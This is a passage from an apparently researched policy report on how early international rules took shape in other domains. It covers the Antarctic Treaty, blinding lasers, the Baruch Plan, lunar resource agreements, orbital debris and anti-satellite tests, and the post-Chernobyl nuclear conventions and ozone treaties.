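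The Antarctic Treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. The original parties, and later ones that do substantial research there, can send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1959, although it refused comparable inspections at home and later resisted them on the Moon. Inspectors at an Antarctic research station would learn very little about Soviet forces, and neither superpower then had weapons there to remove.

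The negotiators left out mining, which nobody could do profitably, but they arranged for the parties to keep meeting. When interest in minerals grew, those meetings produced a mining convention in 1988. Australia and France refused to support it. In 1991 the parties adopted a protocol that banned mining, and it took effect in 1998. The Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, does not provide for regular meetings of its parties. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz in 2020 that any first attempt at international rules needs a body that can adjust them later. The Antarctic example supports his view, since the most important rule about the continent's resources came 32 years after the original treaty.

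### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were working on lasers that could damage a soldier's eyes from a distance. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had been pressing for a ban since the 1980s. The United States opposed a ban at first. Its forces used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and it feared that its troops would face accusations under a ban whenever one of these lasers injured someone.

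In October 1995 states adopted a protocol to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. It took effect in 1998 and forbids them to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye. Other lasers remain legal, and accidental blinding from their legitimate use is not a violation. The Red Cross described the protocol as the first time since 1868, when governments outlawed small exploding bullets, that states had banned a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield. States now also discuss autonomous weapons at the convention's meetings.

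Blinding lasers were close to use. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable one at arms fairs, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted system, which the Pentagon cancelled that autumn. Governments were therefore giving up a real weapon, though not a very valuable one, since an army that can already shoot a soldier gains little by blinding him. Cheap blinding weapons would also have spread quickly, and rich countries' own troops and pilots would have been among the victims. The Pentagon had accepted the principle of a ban shortly before the conference.

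The protocol does not provide for inspections or forbid states to develop or keep the weapons. No government has confirmed the use of a laser built to blind in battle. The protocol may be part of the reason, but armies' lack of interest may explain it equally well.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt at early control came after the atomic bomb had been used but while only the United States had it. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

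The Soviet Union answered five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would then punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Soviet officials objected that Baruch's plan left the Americans with the only bombs throughout the transition and gave them a large say in when it ended. They expected the United States and its allies to dominate the authority, and they saw its inspectors and managers as a threat to Soviet control of Soviet industry. The Americans objected that the Soviet proposal would disarm them immediately in exchange for promises that nobody could check.

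Both sets of objections were reasonable. The country that moved first would have been vulnerable to the other, and neither trusted the other enough to go first. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviets were already building a bomb, which they tested in August 1949, and Stalin would probably have refused any plan that stopped him. Congress was hardly more willing to share, and in August 1946 it passed a law that restricted nuclear cooperation even with Britain.

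Buono finds that lawyers in the late 1950s often cited this failure as a reason to write rules for space before the technology advanced further. They were right that delay had made control harder. But the Baruch Plan came only ten months after Hiroshima, and faster diplomacy probably would not have saved it, because it required the United States to give up a decisive lead and the Soviet Union to stop trying to catch up.

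### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from owning the Moon but doesn't settle whether a company can own what it digs up there. In 1966, developing countries had wanted firmer promises. Brazil's delegation succeeded in moving the duty to use space for the benefit of all countries from the preamble into Article I, but the treaty doesn't explain what this duty requires. Liberia's president, William Tubman, had gone further and called for a moratorium of up to ten years on space exploration.

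The UN's legal subcommittee on space worked on the Moon Agreement from 1972 to 1979, according to Space Hubs Africa's *International Collaboration*, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 1979. The agreement calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". The parties to the agreement must set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible, to manage it and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries.

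American space enthusiasts and companies campaigned against this, fearing that an international body would take the profits from whoever paid for the mine. The Senate never voted on the agreement, and the Soviet Union did not sign it. It took effect only in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth country to ratify, and it still has fewer than 20 parties. No country that has landed a spacecraft on the Moon is a party, though India signed without ratifying. The agreement has not settled every territorial question, even for countries interested in it. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*, records a March 2024 declaration in which Colombia reaffirmed its claim to part of the orbit above the equator.

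In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own resources they extract in space. It then sought support for this position outside the UN. In October 2020 it and seven partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for civilian activity on the Moon and beyond. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes the central clause, in which the signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Supporters often compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water. Critics object that lunar ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself.

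A country can sign the Accords without a space programme, as *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) explains. Oman became the 61st signatory on 26 January 2026, according to *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026). Some other signatories had already joined the Moon Agreement. Saudi Arabia withdrew from that agreement in January 2024 and, according to Astralytical, gave no reason. Austria, whose ratification brought the Moon Agreement into force, signed the Accords in December 2024 and remains in both.

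The Accords could gain legal weight, because lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its parties consistently apply it, when that practice shows they agree on its meaning. But the practice has to reflect the agreement of the parties in general, and China and Russia have stayed out of the Accords and plan their own lunar base. A UN working group has been discussing space resources since 2022 and is due to finish in 2027. Its members will find it hard to propose strict rules now that so many governments have endorsed the American reading.

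### What the successful agreements share

| Agreement | What leading states had to give up | How parties could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military use and new claims, but not existing claims | Inspection anywhere at any time | In force, later extended to ban mining |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Bombs in orbit and territory on the Moon | Mostly their own satellites and radars | In force, with no confirmed nuclear weapon in orbit |
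| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | One kind of laser weapon | No formal means | In force, with no confirmed use |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The American monopoly, the Soviet bomb programme and national control of nuclear industry | International ownership and inspection | No agreement |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Exclusive control of future mining profits | Visits and reports | In force without the main space powers |

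In all three successes, the strongest states gave up little that they valued, and did so at about the same time as their rivals. The agreements were also narrow, leaving out the subjects most likely to cause a refusal, such as existing claims in Antarctica, spy satellites and ordinary military lasers. Harding likewise thinks the limited scope of the Outer Space Treaty was a strength. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, asked for large sacrifices in a disputed order. The Moon Agreement left the details of mining for later but required the parties to accept the principle of sharing in advance, which the main space powers disliked.

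Agreements can succeed without strong verification. The laser protocol has none, while the Baruch Plan, which proposed the most, was never adopted. How much checking a treaty needs seems to depend on how tempting it is to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons, broke it. The temptation can also grow after a treaty takes effect, as the reports about Russia suggest.

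Five cases are too few to separate these conditions, which mostly appear together. The cases also aren't independent, because the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty and the Moon Agreement built on both. The reasoning can also become circular, since it is easy to decide after a successful negotiation that nobody can have wanted the weapon much. The military assessments from before 1967 reduce that danger for space, but the evidence for lasers is more mixed. The best test would be an early attempt to ban something the leading states badly wanted. Of these five cases, only the Baruch Plan, which failed, clearly fits that description.

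## What happens without binding limits: debris and weapons tests in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty does not limit debris or the number of satellites, and the international guidelines on debris are voluntary. Orbit is therefore a good test of what voluntary rules can achieve when many countries and companies share something nobody owns.

### Private gains and shared risks

A company that launches a satellite keeps all the revenue from it. The satellite also makes a collision slightly more likely for every other satellite that crosses its path, and the company bears only its own share of that risk. Nobody owns the orbit, so nobody can charge the company for the rest. A launch can therefore be profitable for one operator even if operators as a whole would be better off without it. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, and overfishing is the usual example.

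In the previous year's report, ESA (2025) put the number of tracked objects at about 40,000, compared with nearly 45,000 at the end of 2025. ESA says about 25,000 of these were in low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres. SpaceX accounts for much of the growth in satellites. Its Starlink internet service has 11,041 working satellites, up from 8,267 a year earlier, and they make up nearly two-thirds of the world's total, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace.

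ESA estimates that 54,000 objects larger than ten centimetres were in orbit in August 2024, including working satellites, along with 1.2 million between one and ten centimetres and 130 million between a millimetre and a centimetre. Objects in low orbit often meet at around ten kilometres a second, so a fragment one centimetre across can wreck a satellite. Operators can steer satellites around objects that tracking networks follow, but most fragments of that size are too small to track.

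### How fragments create more fragments

In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais calculated that collisions between satellites could form a belt of debris around the Earth. Fragments from one collision would cause more collisions, and debris could eventually form faster than it fell back into the atmosphere. This chain reaction is now called the Kessler syndrome.

The number of collisions grows faster than the number of objects, because each collision involves two objects. Suppose a band of orbits contains 10,000 objects, air drag removes 1% of them a year, and each collision adds 1,000 fragments. Drag removes 100 objects a year, so one collision every ten years would keep the total steady. With 20,000 objects, drag would remove 200 a year, but four times as many pairs could collide. Collisions would then happen every two and a half years and add 400 fragments a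 year, so the debris would grow even without more launches. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because they treat a small fragment as being as dangerous as a whole satellite.

Debris stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes, where thinner air slows it less. A dead satellite at 500 kilometres usually falls within several years, while one at 850 kilometres can stay up for more than a century.

ESA ran 100 simulations of low orbit over the next 200 years. If current trends continue, the collision risk ends up four times higher than the level ESA uses as a first target for sustainability. ESA acknowledges that this target is a choice, which assumes the launch traffic of 2014, before the large fleets, and that operators clear 90% of their satellites from low orbit within 25 years. The simulations also suggest that the chain reaction would develop over decades and centuries, which gives governments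 time to act but also makes it easy for them to wait.

### Two weapons tests and an accident

On 11 January 2007 China fired a missile at one of its own old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, and created the largest cloud of debris on record. On 10 February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, in the first accidental collision between two intact satellites. On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, an old Soviet satellite, with a missile. The debris forced the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to shelter in their return capsules. The masses and altitudes below come from ESA.

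| Event | Mass of the satellites | Altitude | Tracked fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese test, 2007 | 958 kg | About 850 km | More than 3,000 |
| Iridium–Cosmos collision, 2009 | 1,553 kg together | About 780 km | About 2,000 |
| Russian test, 2021 | 2,180 kg | 465–490 km | More than 1,500 |

Russia destroyed the heaviest satellite, but its test will probably do the least lasting damage. Many of the fragments fell back within a year, and ESA attributes a spike in falling debris in 2022 to them. ESA's 2025 analysis of close approaches to typical satellites still lists fragments from 2007 and 2009, but no longer any from 2021. But a test at low altitude is more dangerous for people in the short term, because the space station orbits at about 400 kilometres and the fragments pass through that height on their way down.

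Most break-ups have causes other than these well-known events. ESA has counted 661 break-ups since 1957, and confirmed collisions make up less than 1% of them. The leading known cause is the propulsion system, often because fuel left in a tank explodes. Break-ups added more than 3,000 tracked fragments in 2024, mostly for this reason. In one of that year's break-ups, the upper stage of a Chinese Long March 6A rocket broke apart at an altitude of about 800 kilometres, less than two years after another stage of the same type.

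Engineers can prevent many of these explosions by burning or venting the leftover fuel. According to ESA, second stages of the American Delta rocket broke up several times until operators began burning off the fuel in 1981, and Europe made a similar change to its Ariane rocket in 1990. Both changes came before any international guideline. A launch company has its own reasons to fix a design that keeps exploding, although the explosions usually happen after the customer's satellite has separated from the rocket.

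In November 2025 three Chinese astronauts had to delay their return to Earth after finding cracks in a window of their capsule, Shenzhou-20. Chinese engineers suspected that a piece of debris less than a millimetre across had caused the cracks. The astronauts came home nine days late in the capsule that had brought their replacements. The replacements then had no safe way to return until China launched an empty capsule on 25 November.

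Working satellites also endanger each other. In December 2025 a SpaceX executive said that a newly launched Chinese satellite had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that nobody had shared its planned path beforehand. ESA finds that a growing share of close approaches in lower orbits are between working satellites, while debris still causes most of those in higher orbits. Better communication between operators would help with the encounters in lower orbits and would cost them far less than losing a satellite.

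### Who pays for the damage

The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out when a country must pay for damage done by its space objects. A "launching state" is a country that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If the object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if it did nothing wrong. If the object damages another country's satellite, the launching state must pay only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for, but the convention does not define fault.

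The best-known claim concerned damage on the ground. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval reconnaissance satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian and American teams spent months searching for the debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed just over C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada recovered only about a fifth of what it had spent, even though it did not have to prove fault and the satellite's owner was known.

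The Soviet Union tried to make its later reactors safer by moving them to a higher orbit, at about 900 kilometres, when their missions ended. The satellites then ejected their reactor cores, and according to ESA this released droplets of liquid-metal coolant. The procedure better protected people on the ground but left more debris in orbit.

Neither the United States nor Russia made a claim under the convention. If the United States had claimed for Iridium's satellite, it could have argued that Russia was at fault for leaving a dead satellite in a busy orbit. But Russia had launched that satellite in 1993, nine years before the first international guidelines, and it could no longer steer. Russia could have replied that the American satellite was able to move and had failed to do so. But nothing required the American satellite to move, and a public forecast had predicted that the two would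 miss each other by more than 500 metres.

Fault is even harder to prove when nobody knows where a fragment came from. ESA cannot connect about a quarter of tracked objects (11,087) to any launch, and most fragments of a few centimetres are not tracked. China could not have claimed compensation for the damage to Shenzhou-20 without knowing whose debris had hit it. Even when two governments agree on the facts, the convention's claims commission can make a binding award only if both have agreed in advance to be bound.

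More precise guidelines could make fault easier to prove, because a government could point to a specific precaution that another had neglected. But liability would still discourage only careless behaviour that someone can trace, and a company may have closed long before its satellite breaks up.

### From guidelines to national law

In guidelines published in 2002, space agencies mainly asked operators to release as little debris as possible during normal operations, prevent explosions, avoid collisions, and remove satellites and rocket stages from busy orbits once they are no longer needed. The 25-year limit in low orbit comes from the last of these requests.

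In 2007 the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space adopted seven guidelines based on the agencies' work, and the General Assembly endorsed them. They advise against deliberately destroying satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris, but omit the 25-year limit. The committee's technical experts had agreed on the text only weeks after the Chinese test, and China was a committee member. In 2019 the committee adopted 21 broader guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, which also cover national supervision of operators and sharing information on orbits.

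The United States has gone further in its national law. In September 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses commercial satellites, cut the time that satellites may stay in low orbit after their missions end, from 25 years to five. The rule applies to satellites launched since late September 2024, including foreign ones whose operators want access to the American market, but not to the American government's own satellites. The commission has also enforced its debris rules. In 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite too close to the geostationary orbit, the ring about 36,000 kilometres up where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. The fine was tiny for a company of Dish's size, but a regulator can also refuse to grant a company further licences.

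The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set common rules on debris, collision avoidance and cybersecurity from 2030, and apply to foreign companies that sell satellite services in the EU. The American government has objected that the act would burden American companies. The European Parliament and the member states must adopt the act before it becomes binding.

Both measures use access to customers as leverage, much as an importing country can set conditions for modified crops. This works well on a company that wants to sell internet access in Europe or the United States. It works less well on a Chinese satellite fleet that serves mainly China, and not at all on military satellites.

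### A promise not to test

In April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites. That December, the UN General Assembly called on all countries to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, including India's. The countries that voted against were China, Russia, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria.

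Nearly 40 countries have made the pledge. Most of them have never had such a weapon, so they gave up very little. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites in orbit, and of these, only the United States has promised to stop. China and Russia said the resolution did too little because it let countries keep and develop the weapons, and they prefer a treaty against weapons in space. Their description of the resolution is fair, though the objection also suited Russia, which had destroyed a satellite about a year earlier.

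Under the pledge, a country can still build the missiles, test them against empty points in space, attack a satellite with another satellite, or blind one with a laser. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had not destroyed a satellite since 2008 and already knew that its missiles worked. It could also withdraw at any time.

But the narrow scope makes the pledge easy to check. Vaynman and Volpe point out that even a net for clearing debris closely resembles a weapon for capturing satellites, which is one reason governments have failed to ban such weapons. Destroying a satellite, by contrast, produces hundreds of fragments that several countries can track. The pledge also forbids the part of weapons development that most directly harms everyone else's satellites.

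There has been no confirmed destructive test since 2021, and ESA lists no deliberate break-ups in 2025. It is too early to give the pledge much credit, because such tests were already rare. In the fourteen years between the Chinese test and the Russian one, there was one American interception and one Indian one. China, Russia and India also have more satellites to lose than they did in 2007.

### A fee for each year in orbit

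Guidelines and test bans do not remove the economic incentive to launch too many satellites. *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry* (Rao, Burgess and Kaffine, 2020) proposes that operators pay a yearly fee for each satellite in orbit. The fee would equal the cost the satellite imposes on everyone else through added collision risk. A company would then launch a satellite only if it was worth more than it cost the whole industry.

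Suppose each satellite makes $1 million a year before any losses from collisions, and each loses an average of $5,000 a year for every satellite in orbit. With 100 satellites, each loses $500,000 and keeps $500,000, so another company will want to launch one. Companies keep launching until there are 200 satellites and the expected losses use up all the profit.

| Policy | Satellites | Expected collision loss for each | Total left for companies and governments |
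|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 200 | $1 million | $0 |
| A fee of $500,000 in every country | 100 | $500,000 | $50 million |
| No fee, but debris removal halves the risk | 400 | $1 million | $0 |
| The same fee, but one country with enough launches refuses to charge it | 200 | $1 million | $0 |

The fee halves the number of satellites and leaves a total of $50 million a year, the highest possible. Governments collect all of it, which helps explain why companies might oppose the fee even though it makes the industry as a whole more valuable. Debris removal has no lasting effect in this example, because safer orbits attract more launches until the risk returns to its old level.

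The last row shows why all launching states would have to charge the fee. Companies that do not pay it keep launching until the orbit is full, and by then a company that does pay would lose money, so one large exception could make the fee ineffective.

Rao and colleagues use a more realistic model with two parts. The physical part tracks the numbers of satellites and pieces of debris from year to year, and estimates the chance of a collision from historical data. In the economic part, companies launch whenever they expect a satellite's lifetime revenue to exceed its cost. The researchers then calculate how many launches would maximise the total value of all satellites, and what fee would lead companies to choose that number.

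In their projection, the best fee starts at about $14,900 per satellite in 2020 and rises by roughly 14% a year to about $235,000 in 2040. An average satellite made about $2.1 million in profit in 2015, so the fee would take 0.7% of that amount at first and 11% by 2040. The long-run value of the industry in 2040 would be about $3 trillion with the fee, compared with about $600 billion without it. Waiting until 2025 to introduce the fee would reduce the 2040 value by about $300 billion, and waiting until 2035 would reduce it by about $700 billion.

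In another test, even free removal of half of all debris every year recovered at most 9.5% of the value that overcrowding destroyed, and in some cases it made the losses about 3% worse.

Some of the assumptions make these estimates conservative. The model leaves out collisions between pieces of debris, and therefore the Kessler syndrome, and it assumes that everyone obeys the 25-year limit. When Rao and colleagues varied the physical and economic values, the fee increased the industry's value 4.2 to 6.5 times in 95% of trials. That range doesn't account for possible errors in the model itself, and they describe their results as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

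The biggest difficulty is that the economic data end in 2015, before Starlink. A company with thousands of satellites already bears the loss when two of its own collide, so it has more reason to be careful than thousands of separate owners would. The researchers point out that it may also care less about the risk to its competitors. They expect the fee to be too high for small satellites and suggest that a practical scheme should charge each satellite according to the risk it creates. The argument for a fee is more convincing than the exact amount.

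Rao and colleagues think international agreement is possible because each country could collect the fee from its own operators and keep the money, as long as all charged the same rate. They cite the Pacific island states that sell tuna fishing rights at a common minimum price, and the EU's market in emission permits. Both schemes built on existing institutions, but space has no comparable body. Governments would also have to decide how to treat their own satellites. At the end of 2018, 430 of the 1,957 working satellites had acknowledged military users. A company could also try to avoid the fee by presenting its satellites as a government service.

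The researchers suggest that the Liability Convention might also make operators take account of collision risk. But they describe a launching state as liable for any damage its satellite does to another, leaving out the requirement to prove fault. That requirement makes the convention a much weaker substitute for a fee.

### How well voluntary rules have worked

The guidelines have arguably worked fairly well. Nobody has had to abandon a useful orbit. According to ESA, the share of rocket stages that operators steer back into the atmosphere rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade. Near the geostationary orbit, between 70% and 90% of satellites that reached the end of their missions in the past decade moved to a disposal orbit. No treaty required any of this, and negotiating one might have taken longer than the improvement did.

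The figures for low orbit are more mixed. The table below uses ESA's data on satellites whose missions have ended since 2020.

| Mass of the satellite | Meets the 25-year limit | Meets a five-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10–100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% |

Most of the small satellites complied without doing anything, because they flew low enough for air drag to bring them down in time. Their operators may have chosen those orbits because they were cheap to reach. Among satellites that needed to move to meet the 25-year limit, between 5% and 85% succeeded, depending on the year, though the share has been rising. The overall figures are therefore high mainly because more satellites are flying low, and only partly because more operators are following the guidelines.

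Starlink has a large effect on these numbers. SpaceX first planned to put many of its satellites above 1,000 kilometres, but later asked American regulators for permission to fly them at about 550. At the lower altitude, internet connections are faster and dead satellites fall out of orbit sooner. In January 2026 the company said it would lower about 4,400 more satellites to around 480 kilometres for safety. This is restraint, but SpaceX also has more satellites to lose than anyone else. OneWeb's satellites fly at about 1,200 kilometres, where drag would take many centuries to remove them, so their removal depends on their engines still working at the end of their service lives.

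Compliance is lowest among heavy satellites, which do the most harm if they break up because they can produce many more fragments than small ones. More than four in ten satellites over a tonne miss even the 25-year limit. ESA also estimates how much each object adds to the long-term risk by multiplying its chance of a catastrophic collision by the damage the fragments would do. Old rocket stages account for 65% of the total and dead satellites for 30%. The large fleets account for only 3%, assuming 90% of active satellites leave orbit successfully when they retire.

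The space agencies also kept the 25-year limit when they revised their guidelines in 2025, although the evidence no longer supports it. ESA concludes that current compliance is too low to keep low orbit sustainable, and that even the usual target of 90% success would not reduce the amount of debris. The decision to keep the limit supports Rabitz's argument that weak early rules tend to persist. American regulators and ESA were able to tighten their own rules sooner because neither needed the agreement of every other space agency.

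The guidelines have worked best where they recommended something operators already had reason to do. Elsewhere, a binding limit would probably have helped, especially for heavy satellites and for rocket stages left in high orbits. It would have helped most if governments had adopted it before the 1980s, because many of the most dangerous objects are Soviet rocket stages from that decade and the next, and new disposal rules do not apply to them. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country keeps control of what it has launched, so nobody else may remove an old stage without that country's permission, and no rule obliges the owner to pay for its removal.

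## What a disaster or a discovery changes: Chernobyl and the ozone hole

Collisions and weapons tests in orbit have not yet alarmed governments enough to produce a binding limit on debris, and it may take a worse accident. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a crisis briefly opens a "window" for new policy, and that governments then tend to adopt ideas already worked out. On that view, a crisis affects when rules arrive more than how good they are. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl eleven months later. Governments agreed on fairly weak rules within months of Chernobyl, while the ozone rules took longer and were much stronger.

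### The conventions of 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government evacuated the nearest town the next day but did not warn other countries. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences.

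No treaty required the Soviet Union to warn Sweden about the Chernobyl accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, but they were voluntary. In the summer of 1986, government experts in Vienna used them to draft two conventions in about four weeks. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* needed the consent of only three states, so it took effect on 27 October, a month after governments adopted it.

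The notification convention applies when an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The state responsible must then report the time, place and nature of the accident to the IAEA and the countries affected. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, adopted on the same day, requires its parties to tell the agency which experts and equipment they could offer, but each party decides for itself whether to respond to a request for help.

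The duty to notify has a large gap, because the text sets no radiation level above which a state must report. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Most scientists who studied it traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no other country reported one. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia might have had no duty to report the release even if it was the source.

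### Why the first rules dealt with the aftermath

Rabitz points out that the two conventions dealt with the consequences of accidents but did nothing to prevent them. A shock as large as Chernobyl would normally bring major changes, so he takes the small change as a sign of lock-in. Nuclear power had close links with armed forces, universities and government funding bodies, and governments had created international organisations to promote it.

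But the speed of the negotiations could explain the 1986 conventions equally well. The experts had four weeks to write a treaty and would have relied on existing drafts. They had guidelines on notification and assistance but no draft treaty on reactor safety. The most obvious failure in April had also been the Soviet silence, which a duty to notify addresses directly, and even the Soviet Union could accept that duty without changing its reactors.

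The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is better evidence for lock-in, because its negotiators had about three years. Western European governments wanted a treaty partly because they worried about Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe. The convention requires each party to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and sets general duties on the siting, design and operation of power stations. According to Rabitz, it mainly turned existing technical guidance into binding law.

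Article 6 of the 1994 convention leaves governments much discretion over when to close old reactors. If a party cannot bring an old reactor up to standard, it should plan to close the reactor as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when choosing the date. A government that depends on a dangerous reactor can therefore keep it running for years without clearly breaking the rule.

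Enforcement is also weak. Every three years each party writes a report on its own power stations, and the other parties read it, send questions and discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. The discussions are confidential, and the convention provides for no inspections or penalties. Rabitz cites the scholar Kamminga, who attributes such weaknesses to the nuclear industry's influence on the rules. Governments may also have preferred weak rules, since few want foreigners to decide when a power station must close.

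### Did peer review make reactors safer?

Supporters of the 1994 convention think this criticism misunderstands how the convention is meant to work. A regulator that must answer questions from foreign specialists every three years has to examine its own system, and it can use their criticism to demand money or powers at home. The specialists also learn from each other. A regime with inspectors and penalties might have attracted fewer countries, and those that joined might have admitted fewer problems.

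Operators set up a similar system in 1989 by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members send engineers to review each other's power stations. They had good reason to, because another Chernobyl anywhere would have threatened the whole industry. Over the next two decades, the rate of unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns more than halved. This is evidence of better operation, though companies also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since they lose money whenever a reactor stops. Fewer routine faults also do not prove that a rare catastrophe has become less likely.

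Japan's experience shows the limits of peer review. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, despite the convention's rule on separation. In 2007 an IAEA review team noticed part of the problem and asked Japan to clarify how its safety bodies divided their responsibilities, but it couldn't make the government fix it. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, the year after a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima to melt down.

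Pressure from outside the convention seems to have worked better on the most dangerous reactors. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia agreed to close older Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining the European Union, which helped pay for the work. Ukraine closed the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 after a deal with the G7 countries and the European Commission. The Soviet Union had modified its other Chernobyl-type reactors soon after the accident, and several still operate in Russia.

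After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require that new power stations be designed to prevent large radioactive releases, and to have the same aim guide improvements to old ones. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and divide the parties between the original and amended texts. In 2015 the parties adopted the main ideas as a non-binding declaration. The EU had put a similar objective into binding law for its members in 2014. This response to a second disaster, with soft law internationally and a stronger rule in a smaller group, fits Rabitz's argument well.

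### What governments knew about ozone, and when

Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s, first for refrigerators and later for aerosol sprays, foams and cleaning electronics. CFCs don't catch fire or poison people, and they last for decades in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that sunlight would break them apart in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

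The damage had probably begun much earlier. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* uses climate models to calculate when scientists could have detected ozone loss if today's instruments had been in use from 1950. The earliest date is 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. Few people would have had a reason to look then, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have given governments many extra years to act.

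The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s. International negotiations began in 1982 and soon stalled, with each side proposing a rule that would require little change from it. These countries and their allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, and most of them already had one at home. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have left its companies room to grow.

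In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer without settling this dispute. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later protocols. It committed the parties to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs. But the conference resolved to keep working on a protocol and aimed to adopt one in 1987.

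The paper on the ozone hole appeared in *Nature* two months later. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. NASA's satellites had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

The discovery therefore came too late to start the negotiations or set their deadline. Scientists also had not yet settled what caused the hole when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Researchers were still flying aircraft into it to find out whether chlorine or unusual winds were responsible, and two weeks later they announced strong evidence that it was chlorine. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had played no direct part in the talks because nobody could yet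 explain it.

Benedick's account probably understates the effect on politics, since the hole kept ozone in the news while ministers were deciding what to accept. But there were other pressures. A lawsuit had forced the American environmental agency to set dates for deciding on new CFC controls, and American companies preferred international limits to ones that applied only to them. In 1986 their main lobby group accepted the idea of a global limit on growth in CFCs. The discovery had its clearest effect after 1987, when scientists had confirmed the cause and governments agreed to abandon CFCs altogether.

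### How the Montreal Protocol works

The protocol took effect in January 1989. It required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years. Companies therefore knew years in advance how much they could sell, and could plan investments in substitutes.

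Parties can tighten these schedules through "adjustments". If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. An adjustment normally binds every party six months after formal notification, without new ratification, because each accepted the procedure when it joined. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) says that continuous ozone measurements supported these changes.

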